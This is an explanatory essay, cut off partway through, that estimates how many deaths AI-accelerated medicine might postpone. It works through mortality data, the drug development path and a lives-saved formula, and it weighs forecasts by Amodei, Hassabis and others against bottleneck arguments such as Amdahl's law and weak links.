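# How many lives AI-accelerated medicine could save, and what limits the number

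## What a lives-saved estimate has to contain

AI-accelerated medicine uses artificial intelligence to discover, test and deliver treatments sooner than people could without it. Leaders of AI companies and some philosophers think powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can run in millions of copies, could achieve decades of medical progress in a few years and prevent most of the deaths that now happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that 170,000 people will go on dying every day if humanity forgoes superintelligence, whereas medicine could cure all diseases and return the old to youthful health if the launch goes well. He concludes that, judged by the interests of people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for that chance.

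About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. That is the upper limit on the deaths medicine could prevent each year. A lives-saved estimate has to be lower, and how much lower depends on what people die of, how long a new treatment takes to reach them, how many of them ever get it, and what medicine would have achieved without AI.

### Annual deaths and their causes

The number of deaths each year is the most certain input in the calculation. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page with regularly updated United Nations data, give 63 million for 2025. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2025) uses the same UN series and gives 62.39 million for 2024 and 63.14 million for 2025, or 172,975 a day. A separate dataset, the Global Burden of Disease study, gives 60.0 million for 2023. So 62 million is a reasonable middle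 value, with 60 and 63 million as the low and high ones, and this range is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs. A flat 62 million will be too low for estimates that run for decades, because the UN expects annual deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages, to almost 123 million in 2100.

Heart diseases cause 32% of deaths and cancers 18%, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. Together they kill about 31 million people a year. Infectious diseases cause about 14% of deaths, neonatal and maternal conditions around 4%, and accidents a similar share.

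These groups need different things from medicine. Five million children under five die each year, many from infections and birth complications that vaccines, rehydration, basic drugs and newborn care can already prevent or treat. The obstacle for those children is mostly delivery, which would also limit a new drug. For many cancers and for dementia, no existing treatment would prevent death, however well a health system delivered it. It is therefore safer to estimate the lives saved for each cause of death and add the results than to treat the 62 million as one block.

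The cause-of-death figures also simplify by assigning each death a single underlying cause. An 85-year-old who dies with heart failure, diabetes and a slow cancer appears in the data under only one of them. A cure for that disease would still leave the other two.

### The path from idea to patient

A new drug usually starts from a target, most often a protein whose activity seems to contribute to a disease. Researchers identify the target from genetic or biochemical evidence, then validate it by confirming that the protein takes part in the disease and that altering its activity helps. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes the next steps. Chemists search for "hits", molecules that bind to the target and disturb its function, then redesign them over many rounds to improve how tightly and selectively they bind, how well they dissolve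 and how the body handles them. One of the resulting molecules becomes the drug candidate.

The candidate is tested in cells and in animals, mainly to find out whether it is toxic and whether it does anything useful in a living body. Only about 1 potential drug in 1,000 passes from preclinical testing into human trials in the United States, according to *Biomimetic Approaches in the Development of Optimised 3D Culture Environments*. The company then asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to check safety and find tolerable doses. Phase 2 trials give it to patients, first to show that it has an effect and later to choose the dose, according to *Trained Immunity*. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Most candidates fail during these phases. If one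 succeeds, the company submits all its data to the regulator, which decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

After a drug is approved, someone still has to manufacture it in quantity and someone has to pay for it. A clinic within the patient's reach has to stock it, and the staff have to know when to use it.

A single reference path makes claims about speed comparable:

| Stage | What happens | Reference time |
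|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | Target, hits, candidate, cell and animal tests | 5 years |
| Clinical trials | Phases 1 to 3 and the gaps between them | 8 years |
| Regulatory review | The regulator examines the data and decides | 1 year |
| Total, idea to approval | | 14 years |

Manufacture and delivery add time beyond the 14 years. An estimate accounts for them through coverage, the share of people needing a treatment who get it.

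The total fits the usual ranges for the time from research to approval, which are 12 to 15 years in OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) and 10 to 15 in *Trained Immunity*. There is better data on the time from the first human study to approval. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2020. After controlling for special regulatory programmes and other factors, they estimated 9.1 years for a typical drug. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues found a median of about 8 years for drugs that won their first approval anywhere in 2020–2024.

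Both of these measurements end at approval, so they already include the regulator's review, and adding another year of review to the 8.3 would count it twice. The comparable figure is the 9 years that trials and review take together on the reference path. That is slightly longer than the two medians, almost exactly the time for the typical drug of Brown and colleagues, and shorter than the newest industry figure. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data on them, reports in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) that the median for a broader measure, covering whole development programmes, reached 10 years in 2025. The trend gives no reason to shorten the path either. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) lists 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, with the time needed to enrol patients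 rising from 14.9 to 16.3 months in 2025.

Fourteen years is the middle of a wide range. In Smith and colleagues' data, a quarter of programmes took roughly 11 years or more from first trial to approval, while the lung cancer drug sotorasib took about 2.8 years because the FDA granted provisional approval based on tumour shrinkage in a Phase 2 trial.

### Latency and throughput

The 14 years measure latency, the time one treatment takes to get from idea to patient. Throughput is separate: it is the number of new treatments that reach patients each year. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) forecasts 70 to 80 a year over the next five years.

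Suppose 80 drugs reach patients every year, each after 14 years of development, and ignore the failures. At any moment, 80 × 14 = 1,120 future successes are in development. Now suppose AI halves development time to 7 years and changes nothing else. Every drug arrives 7 years sooner. Only 560 drugs are now in development at any moment, so the other 560 reach patients in a one-time burst. After the burst, patients get 80 new drugs a year, as before.

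Suppose instead that AI doubles the number of good candidates entering the path but doesn't change the latency. Patients would see no difference for 14 years, and after that they would get 160 new drugs a year.

A forecast of "a century of progress in a decade" is mainly about throughput, while a promise of a cure by some date is about latency. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. An estimate needs both, because latency largely determines when the first effect appears and throughput largely determines how quickly the benefits accumulate afterwards. Throughput is only a rough guide to the effect on deaths, since a count of launches gives an eczema cream the same weight as a drug for heart failure.

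### The formula

With those pieces in place, the calculation for any single year is short:

deaths postponed in year *t* = annual deaths × treatable share × coverage × fraction of build-up reached by year *t*

*t* is the number of years after powerful AI arrives. The fraction is zero until the first effect. In the simplest version, it then rises in a straight line to 1, and its value during the rise is (*t* − delay) / (years of build-up). The example values below are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic, and only the first has evidence behind it.

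| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths | Everyone who dies in a year | 62 million |
| Treatable share | Share of those deaths that new treatments could postpone if everyone who needed them got them | 50% |
| Coverage | Share of people who need a treatment and get it | 60% |
| Delay | Years until the first deaths postponed | 8 |
| Build-up | Years from then until the full effect | 10 |

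At full effect, 62 million × 0.5 × 0.6 gives 18.6 million deaths postponed a year. In year 13, halfway through the build-up, 9.3 million deaths are postponed. The total is 5.6 million over the first ten years, all in years 9 and 10, and about 140 million over the first twenty. About 1.24 billion people die in those twenty years if annual deaths stay at 62 million.

The estimate multiplies annual deaths, treatable share and coverage, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. Halving coverage halves the number of lives saved, however good the drugs are. The delay affects a ten-year estimate much more than a fifty-year one.

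Under the formula so far, AI gets credit for every improvement after it arrives, including those medicine would have made anyway. World life expectancy at birth rose from 46 years in 1950 to 74 today, as IPS News reports from UN data. Remaining life expectancy at age 65 rose from 11 years to 18, and infant deaths fell from 138 to 26 per 1,000 births. The no-AI baseline is a continuation of that progress. The clean way to account for it is to run the formula with and without AI and take the difference. If a drug would have arrived in 2046 and AI brings it forward to 2036, AI's contribution is ten years of that drug's benefit. The deaths the drug postpones after 2046 belong to the baseline. A shortcut is to define the treatable share as the extra share that only AI makes treatable, but subtracting the baseline would then remove it twice.

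### Lives saved, deaths postponed and life-years

Our World in Data notes that as causes of death become less common, people live longer and die of something else. "A life saved" in these estimates therefore means a death that a treatment postpones by an unspecified amount of time.

The number of years gained per life saved can vary widely. OpenAI credits vaccines against 14 pathogens with saving 154 million lives over fifty years. Vaccines chiefly protect children, and a child who survives infancy can expect about seventy more years. An average 65-year-old can expect 18, and one who has just survived cancer probably fewer. A lives-saved estimate counts each of them as one life. Life-years, the number of deaths postponed multiplied by the average number of years each person gains, reflect the difference. Postponing a million deaths by two years yields 2 million life-years, while postponing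 100,000 deaths in infancy by seventy years yields 7 million.

Death counts can also mislead over long periods. Suppose treatments postpone 10 million deaths a year by five years each. For five years, the world records 10 million fewer deaths annually. From the sixth year, the postponed deaths begin to occur, as many each year as the treatments newly postpone, so the annual total returns to its earlier level. From then on, about 50 million more people are alive at any time than would be without the treatments, but the annual death count no longer reflects this gain. A running total of lives saved also counts someone twice if medicine saves them from a heart attack at 70 and a cancer at 78. Life-years are therefore the better unit for periods longer than about a decade.

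### Multiplying daily deaths by days of delay

The most common mistake is to skip all of this, multiply the number of people who die each day by the number of days a policy would delay AI, and present the result as the policy's death toll. By this method, a one-year pause would kill 62 million people. This treats every death as preventable from the day the AI is switched on. In Bostrom's model, mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds, though he calls the single launch date a simplification and expects his reasoning to carry over to more gradual cases.

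In the worked example, a one-year delay shifts the whole curve one year later. It changes nothing for the first eight years, because no new treatment would have reached anyone by then even without the delay. In each of years 9 to 18, the delayed world is behind by one-tenth of the full effect, so 1.86 million fewer deaths are postponed. By year 19 both worlds are at full effect and the yearly gap closes. The ten gaps add up to 18.6 million deaths. In general, a one-year delay loses one year of benefit at full effect, which equals 62 million postponed deaths only if new treatments can postpone every death and reach every patient.

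The mistake also means counting the wrong people. Almost everyone who dies during the year of the pause would have died on the same day without it. The pause harms patients a decade or two later, who miss a treatment by a year. Some of them would have had that treatment by then through ordinary medical progress, with or without the pause, so the number of lives lost to the pause is below 18.6 million even on the example's own numbers.

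## The speedups that have been claimed and what each one measures

The worked example, which used invented numbers, put the first postponed deaths in year 9 and the full effect in year 18. People who expect much faster results usually rely on a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

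### The argument for a tenfold speedup

Amodei assumes that powerful AI will work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots and direct human technicians. He stresses that it does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and inventing new instruments, and isn't just a better tool for analysing data.

He thinks that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. These are often new ways to measure living things or intervene in them. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR, which lets researchers edit chosen genes in living organisms, and CAR-T therapy, which takes immune cells out of the body and reprograms them to attack a cancer. Each made many later experiments or treatments possible.

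Amodei gives several reasons to think such discoveries depend on talent. More intelligence would add little if they depended mainly on luck or on very long experiments. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects also often began as scrappy afterthoughts, so large budgets can't have been the main reason they succeeded. And many of the discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so different teams could work on them at the same time. For example, nobody needed CAR-T to invent optogenetics, a technique for making neurons fire with light.

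From this he infers that smarter scientists could make hundreds of such discoveries, and guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast. As proof of principle he cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than decades of careful physics modelling.

The history is better evidence that AI could speed up discovery than that it would do so tenfold. It includes only ideas that worked. An idea that looks obvious now would have competed in 1990 with many hunches that led nowhere, and someone would have had to test those too. Researchers may also make repeated discoveries partly because an early success brings them money, staff and equipment. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and he gives no reason to choose 10 over 3 or 30.

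### Why Amodei doubts a century in one year

Amodei expects several things to hold back even a very intelligent AI. Cells take time to grow and animals take time to age, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists need more accelerator results to choose between theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws, habits and ethics also restrict what AI can do, as do the laws of physics. He thinks these limits will slow progress most at the start, because AI will find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower animal ones.

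He is therefore very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though 1,000 years in 10 is the same hundredfold speedup. These positions are consistent if each discovery takes some minimum time but there is no similar limit on how many can be made in parallel. Suppose a discovery takes four rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. A million copies of the AI would still need two years, so the first year would produce almost nothing, but thousands of projects could finish together at the end of the second.

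### What the tenfold figure measures

The claimed tenfold speedup is in the rate of discovery, and it applies only once powerful AI exists. It would not necessarily increase drug approvals tenfold or make deaths fall ten times as fast.

Even the step from discoveries to overall progress needs an extra assumption. If major discoveries drove half of all progress and the other half continued at today's pace, ten times as many discoveries would speed up progress 5.5 times (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Five to 10 years would then produce about 28 to 55 years of progress. Amodei uses the full factor of ten because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

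The step from progress in biology to treated patients is bigger. On the 14-year reference path, a drug that an AI proposes on its first day is approved in year 14. All the discoveries of a compressed century could be made in the first ten years before any resulting drug reached a patient. A new tool such as CRISPR would take even longer to help patients, because researchers first have to work out which treatments to build with it. Amodei argues that highly effective drugs could get through the whole process in about a year, but Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that a drug's chance of success and the length of its trial are separate variables. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly expects testing and approval to limit the speed of drug development once AI can find promising molecules quickly.

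Amodei also predicts outcomes for patients. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so he considers humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, 50 more years would leave 36% of today's death rate, and 100 would leave 13%. He also says that a reduction of 95% or more seems possible, but that would take about 148 years at the same pace, so even a full century of compressed progress would fall short unless the new treatments improve on the trend.

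A tenfold increase in the rate of discovery mainly justifies using a larger treatable share in the lives-saved formula. It helps little in estimating the delay and not at all in estimating coverage.

### From the 2024 essay to the 2026 roadshow

In November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors. In the company's video, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The co-founders were more cautious in their letter to investors, writing that faster progress could "potentially" cure diseases including cancer and Alzheimer's.

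EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares the video with the 2024 essay. In the essay, the 5 to 10 years started only when powerful AI arrived, and each disease had its own qualified goal. Most cancer would disappear, but rare and difficult forms might persist. Medicine would prevent Alzheimer's, but existing damage might be very hard to reverse. Treatment for heart disease would improve. The essay came close to the video's wording only for mental illness, most of which Amodei thought could probably be cured.

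In 2024 Amodei imagined his list coming true 7 to 12 years later if AI advanced quickly, which means 2031 to 2036. The roadshow forecast of "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036, but it drops the condition that AI advances quickly. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out. If it arrived in 2035, the 2024 forecast would move to 2040–2045 and the roadshow forecast would be wrong.

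News coverage had made a similar change earlier. After Amodei spoke at Davos in 2025, one headline read *AI could double the human lifespan in the next 5 years*, but the article below it gave the usual claim of a century of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Doctors and drug developers objected to the roadshow claim at once. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei* (Marcus, 2026) collected other replies. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health, also called the goal impossible. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely. He expected steady, incremental progress because most of biology is still unknown and randomised trials in people take a long time. Marcus is a longstanding critic of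 AI companies and picked replies that agreed with him, so they don't show how expert opinion divides.

Trials and review take 9 years on the reference path, so a drug would have to enter its first human trial by about November 2027 to reach patients by November 2036. Unless trials become much shorter, the treatments that end these four diseases must already be candidates or become candidates within a year. This is a serious problem for the roadshow claim, but it doesn't count against the tenfold rate of discovery, because discoveries can speed up long before patients benefit.

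### Other forecasts, and results so far

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a broader claim in 2025. Dattani and Trefethen, who present the medical podcast Hard Drugs, quote him as saying that AI might help cure all disease "maybe within the next decade or so". He was counting cured diseases, and his decade began when he spoke. Because he hedged with "one day" and "maybe", his statement is closer to a hope with a rough date than to a forecast that anyone could score.

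In September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps "figure out how to cure cancer". The AI publication Transformer points out that the world's AI data centres already use an estimated 30 gigawatts. That comparison is a little unfair, since those data centres mostly do other work. Altman's claim is weaker than it seems, because it covers only the discovery of a cure.

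An earlier post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that anyone who expects a cancer cure in 2200 should see a good chance of getting one within years of AI being able to do human researchers' work. The post responds to calls for a moratorium on AI, and counts daily deaths as a harm of waiting. Like Amodei's essay, it measures time from when AI reaches a certain capability. But it doesn't put a number on "a good chance", and for a cure to come that early, AI would have to shorten every step on the way to patients as well as the research.

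Some claims describe work that AI already does. Anthropic's founders write in their letter that the company's AI can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". That is a speedup of several thousand times, but it applies only to a single document. If the document used to take three months, the saving is under 2% of the 14-year path.

Nobody has yet observed the kind of speedup for patients that these forecasts predict. In August 2026 Amodei wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. He wrote that "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. Transformer added that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by then. The tenfold figure therefore still rests on reasoning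 about past discoveries, with no record of AI-made cures to check it against. The lack of cures doesn't refute the 2024 forecast, because its timeline starts when powerful AI arrives.

### Ten obstacles between AI and a cure

Dattani and Trefethen take up Hassabis's claim directly and ask what AI could do about each obstacle on the way to a cure. Separated out, the obstacles they discuss come to ten. They judged them as follows in 2025:

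| Obstacle | How far AI could relieve it |
|---|---|
| Understanding diseases and finding drugs | A lot where good data exists, including new uses for old drugs |
| Laboratory models of disease | Somewhat; simulated cells are exciting but still need experiments to check them |
| Proof that a drug works in people | Somewhat, through better trial design and recruitment; the wait for results remains |
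| Biomarkers, measurable signs of disease | Somewhat; AI can suggest them, but people have to validate them |
| Safety | Less than for efficacy, in Trefethen's view, because rare harms appear only in large groups |
| Manufacturing | Little for new and complex treatments; simple pills are already cheap to make |
| Delivery | Little; it needs staff, money and working health systems |
| Financial incentives | Little; antibiotics and diseases of poor countries attract few investors |
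| Public trust | Unclear; AI could improve it, but Trefethen calls it the biggest wild card |
| Ambition | Little; people have to decide to act |

AI helps most at the top of this table, where the work consists of finding patterns in information, and least at the bottom, where a better plan can't make up for a shortage of nurses or buyers. In *F Cancer*, Marcus cites an example of weak incentives from an essay by the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky. The cancer drug tanespimycin was difficult to produce and had limited time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify, and a more intelligent researcher would not have changed that.

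The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are tighter constraints (*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that the main limit is a world economy too small to support transformative medicine (*Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, 2025).

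Dattani and Trefethen both conclude that AI will not cure all disease in a decade. Dattani is optimistic about medicine but less certain how much AI will contribute. Trefethen expects sudden jumps in some parts of science, as happened with proteins, and thinks AI agents working as scientists could produce a lot of progress that is very hard to predict. This concession is important because Amodei's argument is about exactly such agents. Their conclusion is a convincing answer to Hassabis but a much weaker one to Amodei's claim about discoveries, since discoveries could come ten times as fast and still leave some diseases uncured after ten years.

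They also raise a problem with "years of progress" as a unit. Drug development has become harder and more expensive, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about ever cheaper computer chips). If the trend continues, the next hundred years of unaided research will produce fewer new treatments for the same money than the past would suggest, so compressing them into ten years would deliver less than "a century of progress" implies.

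### Missing data from living bodies

Another objection bears more directly on the tenfold figure because it concerns discovery itself. Transformer argues that AlphaFold succeeded because protein structure was one of biology's most tractable problems. Researchers had spent decades building the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean collection of measured structures. DeepMind knew what form the answer should take, and scientists already had ways to check it.

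Cancer research has none of these advantages. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a treatment for one of them could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Tumours also change over time and send signals to other organs. A biopsy shows some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells evolve. Cells in a dish are easier to follow but leave out most of the body. Old laboratory records help less than outsiders expect, because nobody collected them for AI and they often lack important details.

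*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds that medicine gives slow feedback. A developer can judge an AI's picture or paragraph within seconds, but a drug's long-term effects on the human body may take years or decades to appear. The post also estimates that the available data is perhaps 0.01% of what curing ageing would need. That number is a guess, but the point about slow feedback doesn't depend on it.

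People who expect faster progress reply that AI can create the missing data. One commenter under the post proposes trillions of miniature experiments on tissue, along with experiments on zebrafish that develop cancer in two to four weeks. In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, another commenter thinks even Amodei is too cautious. The commenter argues that AI would put more intellectual work into these bottlenecks than civilisation has put into any topic, so it seems rash to be confident that no way around them exists.

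Amodei could accept most of the sceptics' facts. His own list of limits includes slow biological processes and scarce data, and the AI he describes runs experiments as well as reading about old ones. He and the sceptics disagree about how many slow rounds of measurement a typical discovery needs, and how often a quick experiment can replace a slow one. A tenfold speedup would be a modest forecast if two-week tests on fish reliably predicted what happens in people. But if researchers have to follow human patients for five years to learn which ideas were right, even a million AIs would spend most of the decade waiting for results. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the question measurable by relating AI's effect on a field to the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

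### The claims side by side

An estimate can use one of these claims only if its unit and starting date match the quantity it is supposed to fill.

| Claim | Unit | Clock starts | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: tenfold speedup, 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | Major discoveries, extended to progress in biology and medicine | When powerful AI arrives | History of past discoveries; AlphaFold |
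| Amodei, 2026, as Constantin reports: four diseases become relics in under a decade | Diseases ended | November 2026 | His own expectation |
| Hassabis, 2025, as Dattani and Trefethen quote him: all disease cured, maybe within a decade or so | Diseases cured | 2025 | His own expectation |
| Altman, 2025, as Transformer quotes him: AI may work out how to cure cancer | One discovery | When 10 gigawatts of computing power is available | Continued progress in AI |
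| Planned Obsolescence: a cancer cure due in 2200 arrives within years | Arrival date of a cure | When AI can do human researchers' work | AI could replace researchers' labour |
| Anthropic's founders, 2026, as Constantin reports: trial reports in minutes instead of months | Time to write one document | Already under way | The company's own account |
| Dattani and Trefethen, 2025: AI will not cure all disease in a decade | Diseases cured | 2025 | Review of ten obstacles |
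| Ricks, 2026, as Marcus quotes him: steady, incremental progress | Progress in medicine, with no number | November 2026 | Gaps in biology; the need for randomised trials |

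## Turning a faster step into a faster whole

Even if AI makes discovery ten times as fast, as Amodei guesses, it shortens only that part of the path. Computer engineers have the same problem when they speed up only one component of a machine. They calculate the overall gain with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

### Amdahl's law on the 14-year path

If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

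speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

The term 1 − *p* is the time that stays the same, and *p* / *s* is what remains of the faster step. Discovery and preclinical work take 5 of the 14 years on the reference path, so *p* is 0.36. With *s* = 10 the whole path becomes 1.5 times faster. Adding up the years gives the same answer:

| Change | Discovery and preclinical | Trials | Review | Total | Speedup |
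|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 8 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Discovery instant | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials halved | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Every step ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 10 |

Once discovery is ten times faster, making it instantaneous would save only another six months, while halving the time trials take would save four years. For the whole path to be ten times faster, a drug would have to go from idea to approval in 1.4 years. If review still took a year, less than five months would be left for discovery, animal tests and all three phases of trials.

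Review takes up 7% of today's path but would take up 18% of the 5.5-year path, so a reform that seems barely worthwhile now could become valuable later.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that speeding up one doesn't change how long the others take. But companies can overlap some steps, and a better drug may need a shorter trial. If it does, the estimator should change the 8 in the table as well as the 5.

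### Ten times as many candidates

Amdahl's law describes latency, but throughput depends on how many candidates go through trials each year and what share of them succeed. The number in trials can't exceed the supply of candidates or the capacity of the available clinics, staff and volunteers.

Suppose 800 drug candidates enter trials each year and 10% succeed, which gives patients 80 new drugs. If AI raises the supply to 8,000 candidates a year but trials can still take only 800, patients will still get 80 new drugs at the same success rate. The extra candidates have some value, because companies can choose the most promising tenth. If better selection doubled the success rate to 20%, patients would get 160 new drugs a year. A tenfold increase, to 800, would require every chosen candidate to succeed.

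If trial capacity also grows tenfold, and the extra candidates are as good as the old ones, patients eventually get 800 new drugs a year. But the first of the extra drugs arrives after 9.5 years, and until then approvals continue at 80 a year, from candidates already in development. Patients therefore get 1,160 new drugs in the first decade and 8,000 in the second, instead of 800 in each.

The same assumptions about AI therefore produce a nearly empty first decade and a full second one. Even this is generous, because it has trial capacity growing tenfold on the first day. If capacity grew steadily over ten years, approvals would reach 800 a year only after about 19 years. (Both versions leave out the one-time burst that comes from shortening discovery.)

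### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of this argument. Amodei uses part of it in a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, where he says that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it is out of planes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below one, inputs are poor substitutes, and the scarcest one limits output however plentiful the rest are.

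Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such inputs "weak links", an idea they take from Michael Kremer (1993) and Charles Jones (2011). In their simplest example, the economy has an infinite amount of every task except one, so total output equals the amount of that one task.

Benjamin Jones applies the idea to research. His model averages the output of many research tasks, giving the most weight to the low values. With an elasticity of one half, this average is a harmonic mean, which is also how Amdahl's law combines speeds. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2, while an ordinary average would rise without limit. Jones cites earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median elasticity of about one half. Those estimates came from differences between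 people's contributions, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation.

In one of his examples, machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending, and making them infinitely productive speeds up progress 2.25 times. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.5 times for eliminating a third of the time. The laboratory can also spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. In medicine, this second gain increases throughput without reducing latency. Money saved on discovery can pay for more trials, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up.

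In this model, the share of tasks that AI takes over matters more than how well it performs them. If AI took over a quarter of human researchers' tasks, progress could become at most four times as fast, even with infinite intelligence. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of the tasks, and at 90% the maximum speedup is 225-fold. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development, where experiments are a large part of the work.

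Historical evidence supports this emphasis. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 87% of American business productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving at their usual pace. They used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement", so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentage. For medicine, the result suggests that an even better AlphaFold would help less than an AI that takes over work people still do in trials.

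In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits and speed up its risks. Every step in developing a cure has to succeed, whereas an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link. A comparison of lives saved with the risk of catastrophe should therefore not assume that both arrive on the same schedule.

### Working around the slow steps

Optimists such as Amodei reply that AI will find ways around many bottlenecks over time. In the table above, this would shorten the 8 years of trials as well as the 5 years of discovery.

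The economists' models allow for this. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier, and so puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

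Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes weak links. But the models suggest that they disagree more narrowly, about how fast AI can remove those links.

Medicine has some slow steps that neither people nor AI can speed up. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years whoever runs it. Researchers can shorten the trial by measuring an earlier outcome, but they first have to show that this outcome predicts survival. Showing that requires slow trials at first, unless old trials already contain the necessary data.

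Evidence that AI can predict trial results would also accumulate slowly. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* (2026) gives an example in which 30% of Phase 2 trials normally succeed. A company that succeeded in five of ten trials could easily have been lucky. It would need six of ten, or ten of twenty, to pass the usual statistical test, and each trial can take two to four years. The arithmetic is correct, though Formation Bio's business is clinical development, so it gains if investors regard trials as the bottleneck.

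If workarounds were succeeding, the time from first human trial to approval would fall for comparable drugs. Regulators would accept a laboratory test or simulation in place of a study they used to require, and trial sites would handle more candidate drugs with the same staff.

The available figures suggest that drug development isn't getting faster. Bain & Company reports that trial timelines have grown by more than a third in a decade and that more than half of trial sites are short of capacity. On average, only 28% of drug companies' AI pilot projects reach regular use. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of powerful AI, though, because most drugs approved now went through trials designed before today's models existed. The length of Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials starting now would show any effect sooner.

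### More candidates, about 50 approvals a year

Formation Bio reports that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled in a decade while US approvals stayed at around 50 a year. It concludes that discovery has not been the main bottleneck.

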